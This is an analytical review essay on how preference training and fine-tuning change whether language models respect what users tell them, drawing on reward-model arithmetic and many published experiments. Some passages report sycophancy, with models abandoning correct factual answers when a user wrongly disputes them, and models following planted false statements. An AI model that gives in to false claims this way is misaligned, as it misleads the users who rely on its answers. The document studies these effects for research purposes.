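*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that this kind of training serves an "average user" who may match no real person. A few thousand raters provide the preferences for models that billions of people use. In one example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. If the starting model is equally likely to give either and β is 0.1, the policy formula implies that the trained model will answer directly about 98% of the time. Gârbacea considers the objection that current assistants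 already serve hundreds of millions of people well enough, and replies that overall satisfaction can hide a minority who are badly served.

These arguments explain why an assistant assumes that a user who hasn't mentioned their kitchen has an oven, but not why it contradicts a user who has said they don't have one. The reward model receives that remark as part of the text, so it is not hidden context, and the averaging takes place separately for each conversation x. Most people who ask about chicken thighs have an oven, but the average for a conversation in which the user says they have none is taken over people without one. Gârbacea's claim that aggregated training treats all requests as equivalent regardless of their context goes further than the averaging argument supports.

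Averaging leads an assistant to contradict a user's earlier remark only if the reward model also gives too little weight to the remark, perhaps because so few comparisons depended on one, and applies to this user what it learned from everyone else. Even when the remark is in the text, the reward model has no information about whether the rater read it, so the reward averages over attentive and inattentive raters.

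### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, raters compare two chicken thigh recipes for a user who has said they have no oven. One is written for the user's gas stove. The other needs an oven but is more thorough, with timings, variations and a side dish. When two recipes are equally thorough and only one suits the kitchen, raters choose the suitable one 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. When two recipes suit the kitchen equally well and only one is thorough, they choose the thorough one 70% of the time, a gap of 0.847.

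If these effects add, the tailored recipe's reward is 0.847 − 0.405 = 0.442 lower than the thorough one's, because raters rewarded fit but rewarded thoroughness somewhat more. The tailored recipe therefore wins about 39% of comparisons. If the starting model is equally likely to write either recipe and β = 0.1, the log-odds of the tailored recipe after training are −4.42. The optimal policy then writes it about 1% of the time, far less often than raters prefer it.

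The 1% figure is sensitive to β and the starting odds. With β = 0.5, it would be 29%. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that wrote the tailored recipe 90% of the time, it would be about 10%. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum. The tailored recipe still becomes less likely than it was before training whenever raters favour the other one overall.

The direction depends on the 60%, which is low for a choice between a recipe the user can cook and one they can't. It could be that low if only about 22% of raters noticed the remark and chose the suitable recipe 95% of the time, while the rest chose as if at random. The two effects would then not simply add, because the attentive raters would mostly choose the suitable recipe however thorough the other one was. The tailored recipe would win 43% of comparisons, and the optimal policy would write it 6% of the time.

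If more raters noticed, the result could reverse. If fit alone won 80% of comparisons, the tailored recipe would beat the thorough one 63% of the time, and the optimal policy would write the tailored one more than 99% of the time. The tipping point is 70%, where fit counts as much as thoroughness. The trained model could therefore change a great deal if raters read somewhat more carefully.

The example also assumes that a recipe can't be both thorough and suited to the user, which is probably its weakest point. If there is a third recipe that is thorough and needs only the gas rings, and the starting model is equally likely to write any of the three, the optimal policy writes the third 98% of the time, even with the original 60% and 70%. The optimal policy is more likely to write the oven recipe than the third only if the starting model was at least 58 times as likely to do so. Real conflicts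 are more likely when suiting the user makes an answer look less complete, such as when the user has asked for short replies or the right response is a question.

### Whether reward models use a stated preference

A reward model that receives the user's statement may still give it too little weight. Pitis and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers where changing the context changes which answer is better, so a model that ignores the context scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, scored 90% when the context was a short criterion for a good answer. It scored 75% when the context described the user's situation and left the judge to infer the criterion, while people scored 95%. "I have no oven" is closer to a situation than to a criterion, because the judge has to work out what it implies for recipes.

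Some models barely responded to the context. When the researchers added an instruction to give higher ratings to bad answers, one reward model's ratings still matched the original human choice 72% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction. Training another model on the reversing pairs raised its score on the situations from 75% to 96%. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula can therefore use context if enough comparisons depend on it. However, the training and test pairs came from the same process, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote them all as single-turn requests.

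Newer reward models still have trouble with stated preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) matches each of four answers in different styles with a request that suits it, such as one for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. The best scores among 24 reward models were 70% on pairs (chance is 50%) and 49% at picking the right answer from four (chance is 25%). The reward model for Tülu 3 scored 63% on pairs, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 scored 55% with its own probabilities as the reward. The requests stated the preference in the same message as the task, which should be easier to handle than a remark several messages back, but differences in style are subtler than a missing oven. Models wrote all the requests and answers, so scores on real users' requests could differ.

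A reward model can do worse with information about the user than without it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) pairs good answers that differ mainly in whether they meet a particular user's criteria. Without information about the user, the best model chose correctly up to 76% of the time, partly because personal criteria overlap with general ones. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general quality, which may have helped. Adding the user's past questions lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into explicit criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. This suggests that the reward models could judge fairly well whether an answer suited the user but had trouble working out which parts of the history mattered.

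### What each side predicts

The two sides make different predictions about a comparison of the same model before and after preference training.

| Measure | If raters mostly notice and reward fit | If general appeal mostly outweighs fit |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | No loss | No loss |
| Application | Contradictions become rarer | Contradictions become more common where the fitting answer looks less complete |
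| Updating | Improves if raters can tell which statement is current | Gets worse where the outdated statement allows a more impressive answer |
| Asking when something is missing | Improves only if raters value what a question leads to | Gets worse |
| Leaving a statement aside | Could get worse if raters take every mention of it as a sign of attention | Little change |

Neither view predicts a loss of recall, because nothing in the formulas removes the user's words from the context. The optimistic view predicts that assistants will improve most at applying what the user said when training includes many comparisons in which only one reply respects an earlier remark. If general appeal is the problem, answers that meet a constraint should become rarer even when the user hasn't stated it, and they should decline faster with a smaller β.

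A model could give fewer suitable answers after training and still be using the remark. In the recipe example, suppose that before training the model writes the stovetop recipe 50% of the time with the remark and 20% without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. Thoroughness earns the same reward with or without the remark, but suiting the gas rings earns a reward only with it. After training with β = 0.1, the model writes the stovetop recipe about 1% of the time with the remark and almost never without it, so the difference has fallen to about 1 point. But the remark now multiplies the odds of a stovetop recipe by about 230, up from 4 before training. Training has made the model more responsive to the remark, but the reward for thoroughness has made the stovetop recipe so rare that the difference in percentage points is small.

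A reward model that ignored the remark would add the same reward gap to both versions of the conversation, so the remark would still multiply the odds by 4. Researchers who compare conversations with and without a remark should therefore report odds as well as percentage points. If the multiplier shrinks after training, a general reward for thorough answers can't be the whole explanation. Either the rewards favoured the stovetop recipe less when the user had asked for it, or training didn't bring the model to the optimum, which is quite possible when one network has to learn from every conversation at once.

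## Experiments comparing models before and after preference training

Researchers have tested several behaviours in the same model before and after preference training, with mixed results. The training made models worse at choosing when to ask a question, but it made their advice more practical. It made one model much more likely to give in to a user who wrongly disputed its answer, and another slightly less likely.

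### Asking and acknowledging

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared the grounding acts of people and models. The models are old by now (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models with 7 billion parameters), but the researchers followed the open ones through each stage of training.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections. In the first, trained helpers gave emotional support to people with a problem. In the second, teachers taught English in a chatroom, and in the third, crowd workers tried to persuade others to donate to charity. The researchers replaced the messages of the helper, teacher or persuader one at a time. For each replacement, they gave a model only what the two people had written up to that point and an instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist", and the model wrote the next message. The comparison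 was fair because model and person always replied to the same history, but the researchers couldn't tell whether a missing question would have caused trouble later.

The study counted three grounding acts. A clarifying question checks the meaning of something already said. For example, a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead told the student that leading a class is a big responsibility. A follow-up question asks for more information, as when a helper asks whether someone is happy about a new job they just mentioned. An acknowledgement only signals understanding, so "I understand" followed by advice doesn't count.

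GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied a lot. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its teaching messages, almost as often as the teachers (12.0%). In the emotional support conversations, it asked them in 10.8% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for the helpers, and it never asked a clarifying question.

A simple count rewards unnecessary questions too, so Shaikh and colleagues also used Cohen's κ (kappa), which measures whether the model and the person used an act in the same places:

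κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the two agree about whether to use the act, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a model and a helper each ask follow-ups in 28% of messages and agree on 70% of messages. They would agree on about 60% by chance, so κ is about 0.26. The study multiplies κ by 100, which gives 26. When two therapists each wrote the next message for the same support conversations, their κ for follow-ups was 36 on this scale, so 100 is not a realistic target.

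To see where the gap came from, the researchers trained the base model Mistral 7B with SFT and then with DPO, and saved ten copies during each stage. They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real people's preferences with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT. For the emotional support conversations, the table gives the share of helper messages that contained each act, with κ in brackets. For people, κ is the agreement between the two therapists.

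| Who wrote the message | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% (36) | 12.9% (30) | 3.1% (48) |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0% (18) | 12.1% (27) | 0.5% (12) |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 16.0% (15) | 19.1% (19) | 0.9% (10) |
| Llama 7B base | 15.6% (18) | 15.3% (23) | 3.0% (14) |
| Llama 7B after SFT | 15.2% (19) | 16.7% (29) | 2.2% (14) |
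| Llama 7B after SFT and DPO | 11.2% (12) | 16.1% (18) | 2.1% (5) |
| Llama 7B after SFT and PPO | 12.1% (13) | 14.1% (20) | 2.6% (7) |

Mistral's κ showed no trend during SFT. During DPO it fell for all three acts, and its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions. These correlations show that the decline was fairly regular, but they don't measure its size. The table shows falls of 3 to 8 points, and the individual scores have margins of error of about 8 to 16 points. The DPO run also began from the SFT copy with the highest κ of ten. Its high score was probably partly luck, so some decline was likely anyway, although luck would explain an early drop better than a steady one.

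The Llama results make the finding more convincing because they come from a different model and different preference data. On average, κ was 39.0% lower after PPO and 42.5% lower after DPO than after SFT alone.

Some of these acts became more frequent even though κ fell. Mistral acknowledged more often after DPO than after SFT, and more often than the human helpers did. It also asked more clarifying questions, though only roughly 10 in 1,100 messages rather than 5. Llama asked slightly more clarifying questions after PPO too. Only follow-up questions became rarer in all three comparisons. Timing worsened more consistently, as the trained models used these acts where people did something else.

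The preference data may explain part of this. In UltraFeedback, the set of comparisons used for Mistral, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. This fits the argument that a judge who sees only one reply undervalues questions. But the count includes questions of every kind, and the researchers didn't test whether balancing the data would help.

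Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, without overdoing it. Follow-ups nearly quadrupled to 42.3% of messages, well above the human rate. Agreement with people hardly improved for acknowledgements and clarifying questions, but κ for follow-ups rose from 12 to 26, higher than for any other model they tested. Their conclusion that agreement hardly improved therefore doesn't hold for follow-ups. The instruction evidently improved the timing of follow-ups somewhat, but it also made GPT-3.5 produce too many of them.

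The study's main limit is that it measures asking and acknowledging, but not whether an answer contradicts what the user said. It is also only an indirect test of asking when something is missing, because the measure counts a question as needed exactly when a person asked one. The conversations came from research collections, though some of the same researchers later studied logs of real use.

### Using what the request says

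Other evidence suggests that preference training helps models use the information in a request. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired labellers to rate answers from InstructGPT and its base model, GPT-3. InstructGPT more often followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the user's input, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

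These results measure whether a model uses what the user has said more directly than a count of its questions does, but they don't show which stage of training caused the improvement, because GPT-3 had gone through neither SFT nor preference training. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version with SFT alone about 73% of the time. That comparison isolates the preference stage, but it measures overall appeal, which depends on much more than respecting the user's constraints. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as asking for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Users who mention their circumstances over a long conversation often end up with several constraints too.

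In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tested whether models at separate stages of training give practical help to people who need it, or only sympathy. In one example, a user who has just lost a job is scared, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A rater scores each answer by ignoring every purely supportive sentence and judging whether the rest is still a useful reply.

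On 65 requests that combined distress with a hard practical constraint, OLMo 2 7B failed 34 times (52.3%) as a base model, 34 times after SFT and 9 times (13.8%) after DPO. Several recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't fail on any of these requests.

This is a large improvement at the stage in question. However, the deletion test only checks whether practical help remains. Ariel and Laban score separately whether an answer takes the constraint into account, and they note that advice can be substantial and still ignore it. A detailed oven recipe would pass the deletion test. The result therefore shows that DPO made the model address what the user wanted, but it is weaker evidence that the model respected what the user had ruled out. Two other models did most of the scoring for this comparison. Across the wider benchmark, their scores on this measure agreed only moderately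 with those of outside human raters (a κ of 49 on the scale above).

Preference training can also directly teach a model to use a text that the user supplies. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares nine training recipes applied to the same starting model. DPO on pairs that rewarded using the supplied text produced the largest gain. However, other fine-tuning can make models rely less on such texts.

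### Adapting to how the user writes

Audience design includes style as well as content. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to the way a user writes. They used ten series of open models with public copies from each stage of training, and prepared 287 requests, each in Standard American English and in several other versions, including British English, informal English and African American English (AAE).

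The method compares a model's replies to a request with and without a particular way of writing, instead of with and without a statement from the user. A score of 1 means the replies to the two versions differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the replies don't differ at all. The score excludes wording copied from the request.

OLMo 2 7B scored 0.17 for matching British spelling as a base model, 0.12 after SFT and 0.06 after DPO. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then made almost no difference. DPO reduced the matching of informal English in all ten series and of British spelling in nine.

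The models could still write in these other ways when asked. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B used AAE features at 57% of their rate in authentic text when the request called for them, but at about 1% by default.

The recipe example showed that a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model has become less responsive to the user. Kou and colleagues measured something very close to the multiplier in that example, the factor by which the user's remark changes the odds of an answer. They took pairs of replies that differed only in features of the variety, and calculated how much DPO had changed the odds of the matching reply over the standard one, first for a user who writes in that variety and then for a user of Standard English. The difference between the two changes shows whether DPO made the user's own writing matter more or less.

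For British spelling in OLMo 2 7B, the multiplier hardly changed, even though the score for matching it had halved. A general push towards American spelling would produce this pattern. For AAE, the multiplier shrank in nine of the ten series. In OLMo 2 7B it shrank by 0.018 per token on a logarithmic scale, which would divide it by about six over a reply of 100 tokens. A push that applied equally to all users can't explain this shrinkage.

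Not every user wants an assistant to imitate their dialect, and Kou and colleagues leave that choice to the dialect's speakers. But a user with no oven certainly wants a recipe that works without one. Raters would presumably also have more reason to reward a usable recipe than a matching dialect, so preference training may preserve an assistant's use of facts about the user better than its matching of the user's style.

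### Giving in to the user

The effect of preference training on a behaviour can depend on who wrote the answers in the comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes a test in which the user insists that a model's correct answer to a factual question is wrong. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Tülu 3 8B switched slightly less often after DPO than before.

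This is related to updating, but the right response is different. An assistant should accept a user's correction to what they have said about their own circumstances, such as how many of their gas rings work, but it should not accept a false claim about the world just because it is the latest thing the user said.

In nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving in was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also had the two Qwen models write new answers for Tülu 3's preference data, and with those pairs Tülu 3's rate more than doubled during DPO.

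Very few of the original pairs involved users disputing an answer, and only 11 of about 260,000 included a factual correction from the user. This complicates the earlier argument that a comparison teaches a model to use a remark only if the two replies treat the remark differently. The model evidently learned a general tendency from many small differences between its two teachers. If one teacher were also better at respecting what users had said earlier, preference training might pass that on, even through pairs about something else, but the study did not test this.

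The contrast between good and bad answers seems important, since SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase. *Olmo 3* reports a similar difference in general ability for the reasoning version of the model. DPO improved its scores, while further SFT on the same preferred answers lowered all of them.

### Longer conversations

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B in conversations with up to eight user messages. The last message was a complete request on a related topic, so Olmo could answer it without the earlier messages. A judge model compared this answer with the one Olmo gave when it received the request on its own. A win rate of 50% would mean the earlier conversation did no harm.

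The model won 30.1% of these comparisons after SFT and 35.0% after DPO on single-turn pairs. The conversation made its answers worse both times, but slightly less so after DPO. Because the model doesn't need the earlier messages, this is closest to a test of whether it can set a statement aside, and a model that forgot those messages completely would do fine.

Training on longer conversations helped more than this round of DPO did. Further SFT with 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations raised the win rate to 42.9%, and adding 10,000 multi-turn pairs to the DPO data raised it to 41.2%. The SFT version scored somewhat lower on tests of knowledge and instruction following, while the DPO version's scores barely changed. Multi-turn conversations can be scarce in training data. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that 95.5% of the examples in the Tülu dataset consist of a single request and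 answer.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can make a model more accurate even though it asks for clarification less often. In *ICPO*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B this way on maths problems. They tested it in simulated conversations where the user starts with an incomplete problem and supplies the missing conditions later. The trained model answered directly more often and asked for clarification less, yet its final accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.2%.

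Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to better maths, which is plausible because the model's average on ordinary maths tests also rose by about 10 points. It may not have become any better at handling the conversation. Still, the result shows that a drop in clarifying questions, like some of the drops in the Llama comparison, doesn't have to mean worse answers.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of preference training on whether a later answer respects something the user said several messages earlier. Graf and colleagues used long enough conversations, but their final requests don't depend on what came before. Ariel and Laban's requests contain constraints, but each request fits in a single message.

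The models for such an experiment already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses copies of Olmo 3 7B from each stage of training, and a researcher could run the with-and-without comparison on each copy. The experiment would need at least one more model family, such as Tülu 3, because the results on giving in to users suggest that different preference pairs could reverse the answer.

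## Experiments on fine-tuning and reliance on text the user supplies

Researchers have done more work on the related question of whether fine-tuning changes how much a model relies on the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. They call this a knowledge conflict. In one test, the prompt contains a made-up passage in which Afghanistan moves its capital to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, followed by a question about the capital. A model that relies on the passage answers Herat, and one that relies on its training answers Kabul. The oven recipe resembles the Kabul answer, because the model would probably have written the same recipe without the user's remark.

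### Reliance that rises and then falls

The Herat passage comes from *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024). The researchers applied SFT to three base models of about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Pythia and Mistral) using three public instruction datasets, and tested each model every 50 steps. They expected the models to rely more on the prompt as training went on, because such datasets include many requests to work from a supplied text.

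As Llama 2 trained on the Tülu dataset, the share of its answers that followed passages like the one about Herat first rose from 40% to almost 90%. It then declined gradually, although the model's average score on standard tests of maths, knowledge and reading kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared with all three models and all three datasets. Adding an instruction to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent the fall.

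A third set of tests, alongside the passages and altered biographies, used famous quotations. The model has to write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", although it has often seen the phrase completed with "fonder". Llama 2 followed this instruction 40% of the time before fine-tuning. That rose to a peak of 70% during fine-tuning and then fell.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the drop in reliance. The first was that the model had learned facts during SFT that contradicted the test passages. They removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the Alpaca dataset, and reliance on false passages about capitals still fell. The second was that too few training examples came with a text to use. They kept only those that did, about 30% of Alpaca, and reliance still fell. It fell even on SQuAD, a reading dataset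 in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

Removing the quarter of training examples whose answers the model could best predict without the supplied text almost eliminated the fall. Suppose that one training passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, and another that Einstein did. The model needs the passage to say what Emmy played, but it can answer the question about Einstein from memory.

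Early in training, the model makes large errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them teaches it to use the passage. Once it has learned to do so, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's. The model can reduce that error by drawing more on what it already knows, which shifts it back towards memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model with a single layer. They tracked the quantity

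M = P(prompt's answer) / (P(prompt's answer) + P(remembered answer))

for a question where the two answers differ. Under their assumptions, M is higher after the first training step than before it, and lower again after the second. Real models have many layers and train for thousands of steps, so the filtering experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the proof is.

The remedies had limited success. Filtering lowered scores on standard tests, and it is difficult with datasets that don't separate the request from the supporting text. Adding examples with deliberately false passages, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved results on the altered biographies but not on the quotations, and it reduced accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Training only the parts of the network that determine where it directs attention helped with the passages about world events, but not with the biographies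 or quotations.

The same reasoning may apply to conversations. In a training conversation, a user might mention gas rings and then ask about storing rice, and the example answer would be just as predictable without the remark. If most remarks in the training data are redundant in this way, SFT does little to reinforce the model's use of them. However, Goyal and colleagues did not test conversations, and a model has no stored fact about a particular user's kitchen to use instead.

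### A planted sentence and the role markers

A model can rely on a user's text only if it can find the relevant part. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*. They planted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text and then asked about it. They ran 400 tests on eight open models, varying the length of the text and the position of the planted sentence, and scored each answer by the share of the planted sentence's keywords it contained. For each model, they compared the base version with the developer's finished assistant.

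Six of the eight assistants did worse than their base models. Most of the losses were small, but one model dropped from 100% to 84.7%. When the researchers removed the chat template with its role markers, all eight assistants improved, and the one that had scored 84.7% rose to 99.3%. The models could evidently still find the sentence after training, but something they had learned about text in the chat format interfered.

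Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. As a model produces each token, components called attention heads weight the tokens so far, which determines how much each one contributes to the head's output. In each test, the researchers examined the one head in a middle layer that gave the most weight to the user's text. In every model, adding the role markers reduced the weight on the user's text and increased the weight on the assistant's own words.

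This doesn't show that lower attention causes the errors. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also gave less weight to the user's text, yet they found the planted sentence every time in texts of under 4,000 tokens. To test the link directly, the researchers changed the attention weights in selected heads of two Llama 2 assistants. They multiplied the weights on everything except the user's text by a factor α between 0 and 1, then rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. For example, if the user's text had 60% of the weight, α = 0.5 would raise its share to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 75%.

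| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | With steering | Llama 2 13B Chat | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the planted sentence | 99.2% | 99.4% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Answering from a passage (QuAC) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Reading plus arithmetic (DROP) | 44.2% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 45.8% |

For the larger model, steering recovered a little under half as much as removing the role markers did. That is modest, especially since the researchers chose the best α for each model on the planted-sentence task itself. Scores on DROP, where the model has to count, sort or add up what it finds, fell by 0.4 points or less. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that forcing attention onto the user's text can impair other abilities, but such a small fall is weak evidence. Steering is also incompatible with some of the faster ways of computing attention.

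The choice of SFT data made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model on three public datasets. The resulting models found 34%, 74% and 98.5% of the planted information, although the test texts for the 74% model were shorter. They also used a small model's attention to the user's messages to estimate how many training examples depended on the user's text. Only 10% to 23% passed their main threshold, depending on the dataset.

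They then added a special token to the requests that passed and trained new models on the marked data. With the token included at test time, accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The model that had found 34% of the planted information now found 70%, but its rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. The token works rather like a reminder from the user, so the gain doesn't show that the model would use the text without such a reminder.

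All these tests measure recall or simple reading. A user's remark about an oven is much easier to find in a five-message chat than a sentence about a sandwich in thousands of tokens of unrelated text. The finding about role markers could still matter in the short chat, because the remark has a user label and competes with the assistant's own replies. If one of those replies repeats that the user has only gas rings, the information also appears under the assistant's label, which might help, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

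### Short falsehoods and longer passages

A model may also find a statement and then reject it. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tests base models and their tuned versions with false statements about sports, languages, company headquarters and capitals. The short prompts are a false sentence followed by the start of the same sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The longer prompts surround the falsehood with invented evidence, such as a career in the NBA. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model continued with the false answer.

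| Model | Short, base | Short, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models followed the short falsehood that Messi plays basketball far less often than the base models did, but a longer passage persuaded them almost as easily. Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism about unsupported claims. That would be sensible, although it offers little protection against well-written misinformation.

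The format of the prompts suggests other explanations. The short prompt begins to repeat a sentence, and a base model may complete the repetition, so some of the drop could reflect a weaker tendency to copy rather than more scepticism. Besides differing in its evidence, the longer prompt states the false answer several times and ends with a question and the start of an answer. Neither prompt used role markers, so the tuned models were not working in a normal chat format.

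The way a passage is written had already caused confusion in this field. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. In the other, models read fluent passages written to support the false answer and followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, since a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original name.

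Jeripity Venkata also tested newer and much larger assistants on 450 factual questions, placing one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The low rates for the small tuned models therefore don't carry over to these assistants in an ordinary question format. The study included no base models, so it can't show what training changed.

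The assistants were less compliant when they had already answered the question. If the user then cited a new source that disagreed, Claude followed the source 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study resisted more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. The prompt's wording had an even larger effect. When it told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

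People usually tell an assistant things in their own voice, and often as beliefs. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compares how base and tuned models respond to contradictory claims worded that way. The base models generally followed the claims at least as often as the tuned versions, which fits the results for short falsehoods. But the tuned version of Qwen3 8B agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more than its base version did, and for the smallest Llama 3 model, the direction depended on how the claim expressed certainty or evidence. So even for claims about the world, tuning doesn't always make models more likely to ignore the prompt.

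### The same attention heads, with different weights

Pandere and colleagues also examined what tuning had changed inside the models. They distinguish between context heads, which are attention heads that mainly push a model towards the answer in the prompt, and memory heads, which mainly push it towards the answer from training. Tuning might make a model rely on a new set of heads, or it might change how strongly the same heads influence the answer.

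They scored every head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers. On the short prompts, eight or nine of the ten most important heads in each base model were also among the top ten in its tuned version. Two random sets of ten would seldom share more than one. Only two or three heads per model family switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory.

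To test whether high-scoring heads affect the answer, the researchers disabled the five strongest context heads in each model by replacing their outputs with an average. The base models then followed the false statement 31 to 83 percentage points less often, and the tuned models 10 to 34 points less often. The tuned models' rates had less room to drop because they were already low. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

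These results support the view that fine-tuning reweights existing components rather than replacing them, at least in models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the connections between components. Of the 50 most important connections, the base and tuned versions shared 38 in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. That is far more than expected by chance, but fine-tuning may still have changed some connections.

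*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports a similar result for training that makes a model rely more on the prompt. In the trained copies the researchers examined, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as in the starting model, an instruction-tuned assistant.

Before this training, they had also estimated a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished following the prompt from following memory. Pushing the DPO-trained model toward memory along that direction removed most of its gain. Pushing the original model toward the prompt, without DPO training, produced 35% of the gain at a strength that passed the researchers' checks for side effects. Together with the recovery Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the role markers, this suggests that a tuned model that neglects the prompt can still use it. Further training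 may only need to change how much weight the model gives the prompt.

### Training with and without supporting text

If redundant examples teach a model to rely on memory, examples that come with useful text should teach it to rely on that text. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, used a dataset of 29,000 instructions to train two versions of each of three base models. One version was trained on example answers with supporting passages, and the other on the same kind of examples without the passages.

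On 11 tests that supplied a relevant passage, the version trained with passages scored 3.8 to 6.3 points higher on average. Its advantage was larger on a set of questions where the passage contradicts common knowledge: 75.1% against 54.1% for Llama 2, 72.3% against 60.7% for Llama 3.1, and 71.0% against 58.2% for Qwen 2.5. It did not score higher on every test; on one of the 11, for instance, the Llama 2 version trained with passages scored almost 10 points lower.

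The training also changed how the models processed the passages. The supplied passage received the most attention for 24% of the tokens in the answer in the Llama 3.1 version trained without passages, and for 61% in the version trained with them. Lee and colleagues then ran each question with and without its passage and compared the model's internal activity. The average similarity between the two runs was 0.83 for the version trained without passages and 0.55 for the version trained with them, where 1 would mean that the passage had changed nothing.

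However, the models trained with passages answered fewer questions correctly when the prompt didn't include one. An even mixture of examples with and without passages gave the best balance in a single model. Keeping two models and choosing between them according to whether the prompt included a passage did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6. That rule wouldn't help much in a conversation, where there is nearly always earlier text and the model has to work out which parts matter. Lee and colleagues also assumed that the supplied text was relevant and reliable, so their results don't show whether the models could ignore an irrelevant statement.

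In an older experiment, *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off by training models in sequence. They first taught LLaMA 7B to answer from supplied passages, then fine-tuned it on general instructions, leaving out examples that came with a passage. Its score for keeping to the supplied text fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries and questions that called for full sentences. Short answers also became less faithful, so longer answers don't fully explain the drop. When the researchers trained a finished chat model to answer from passages, its score for following open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%.

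Ouyang and colleagues had found the opposite for InstructGPT, which made up less information than its base model on tasks that required keeping to the user's text. The studies differ in many ways, but their training examples plausibly explain the conflicting results. Fine-tuning can weaken or strengthen a model's ability to use supplied text, depending on how often the training examples require it.

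### Facts about the world and facts about the user

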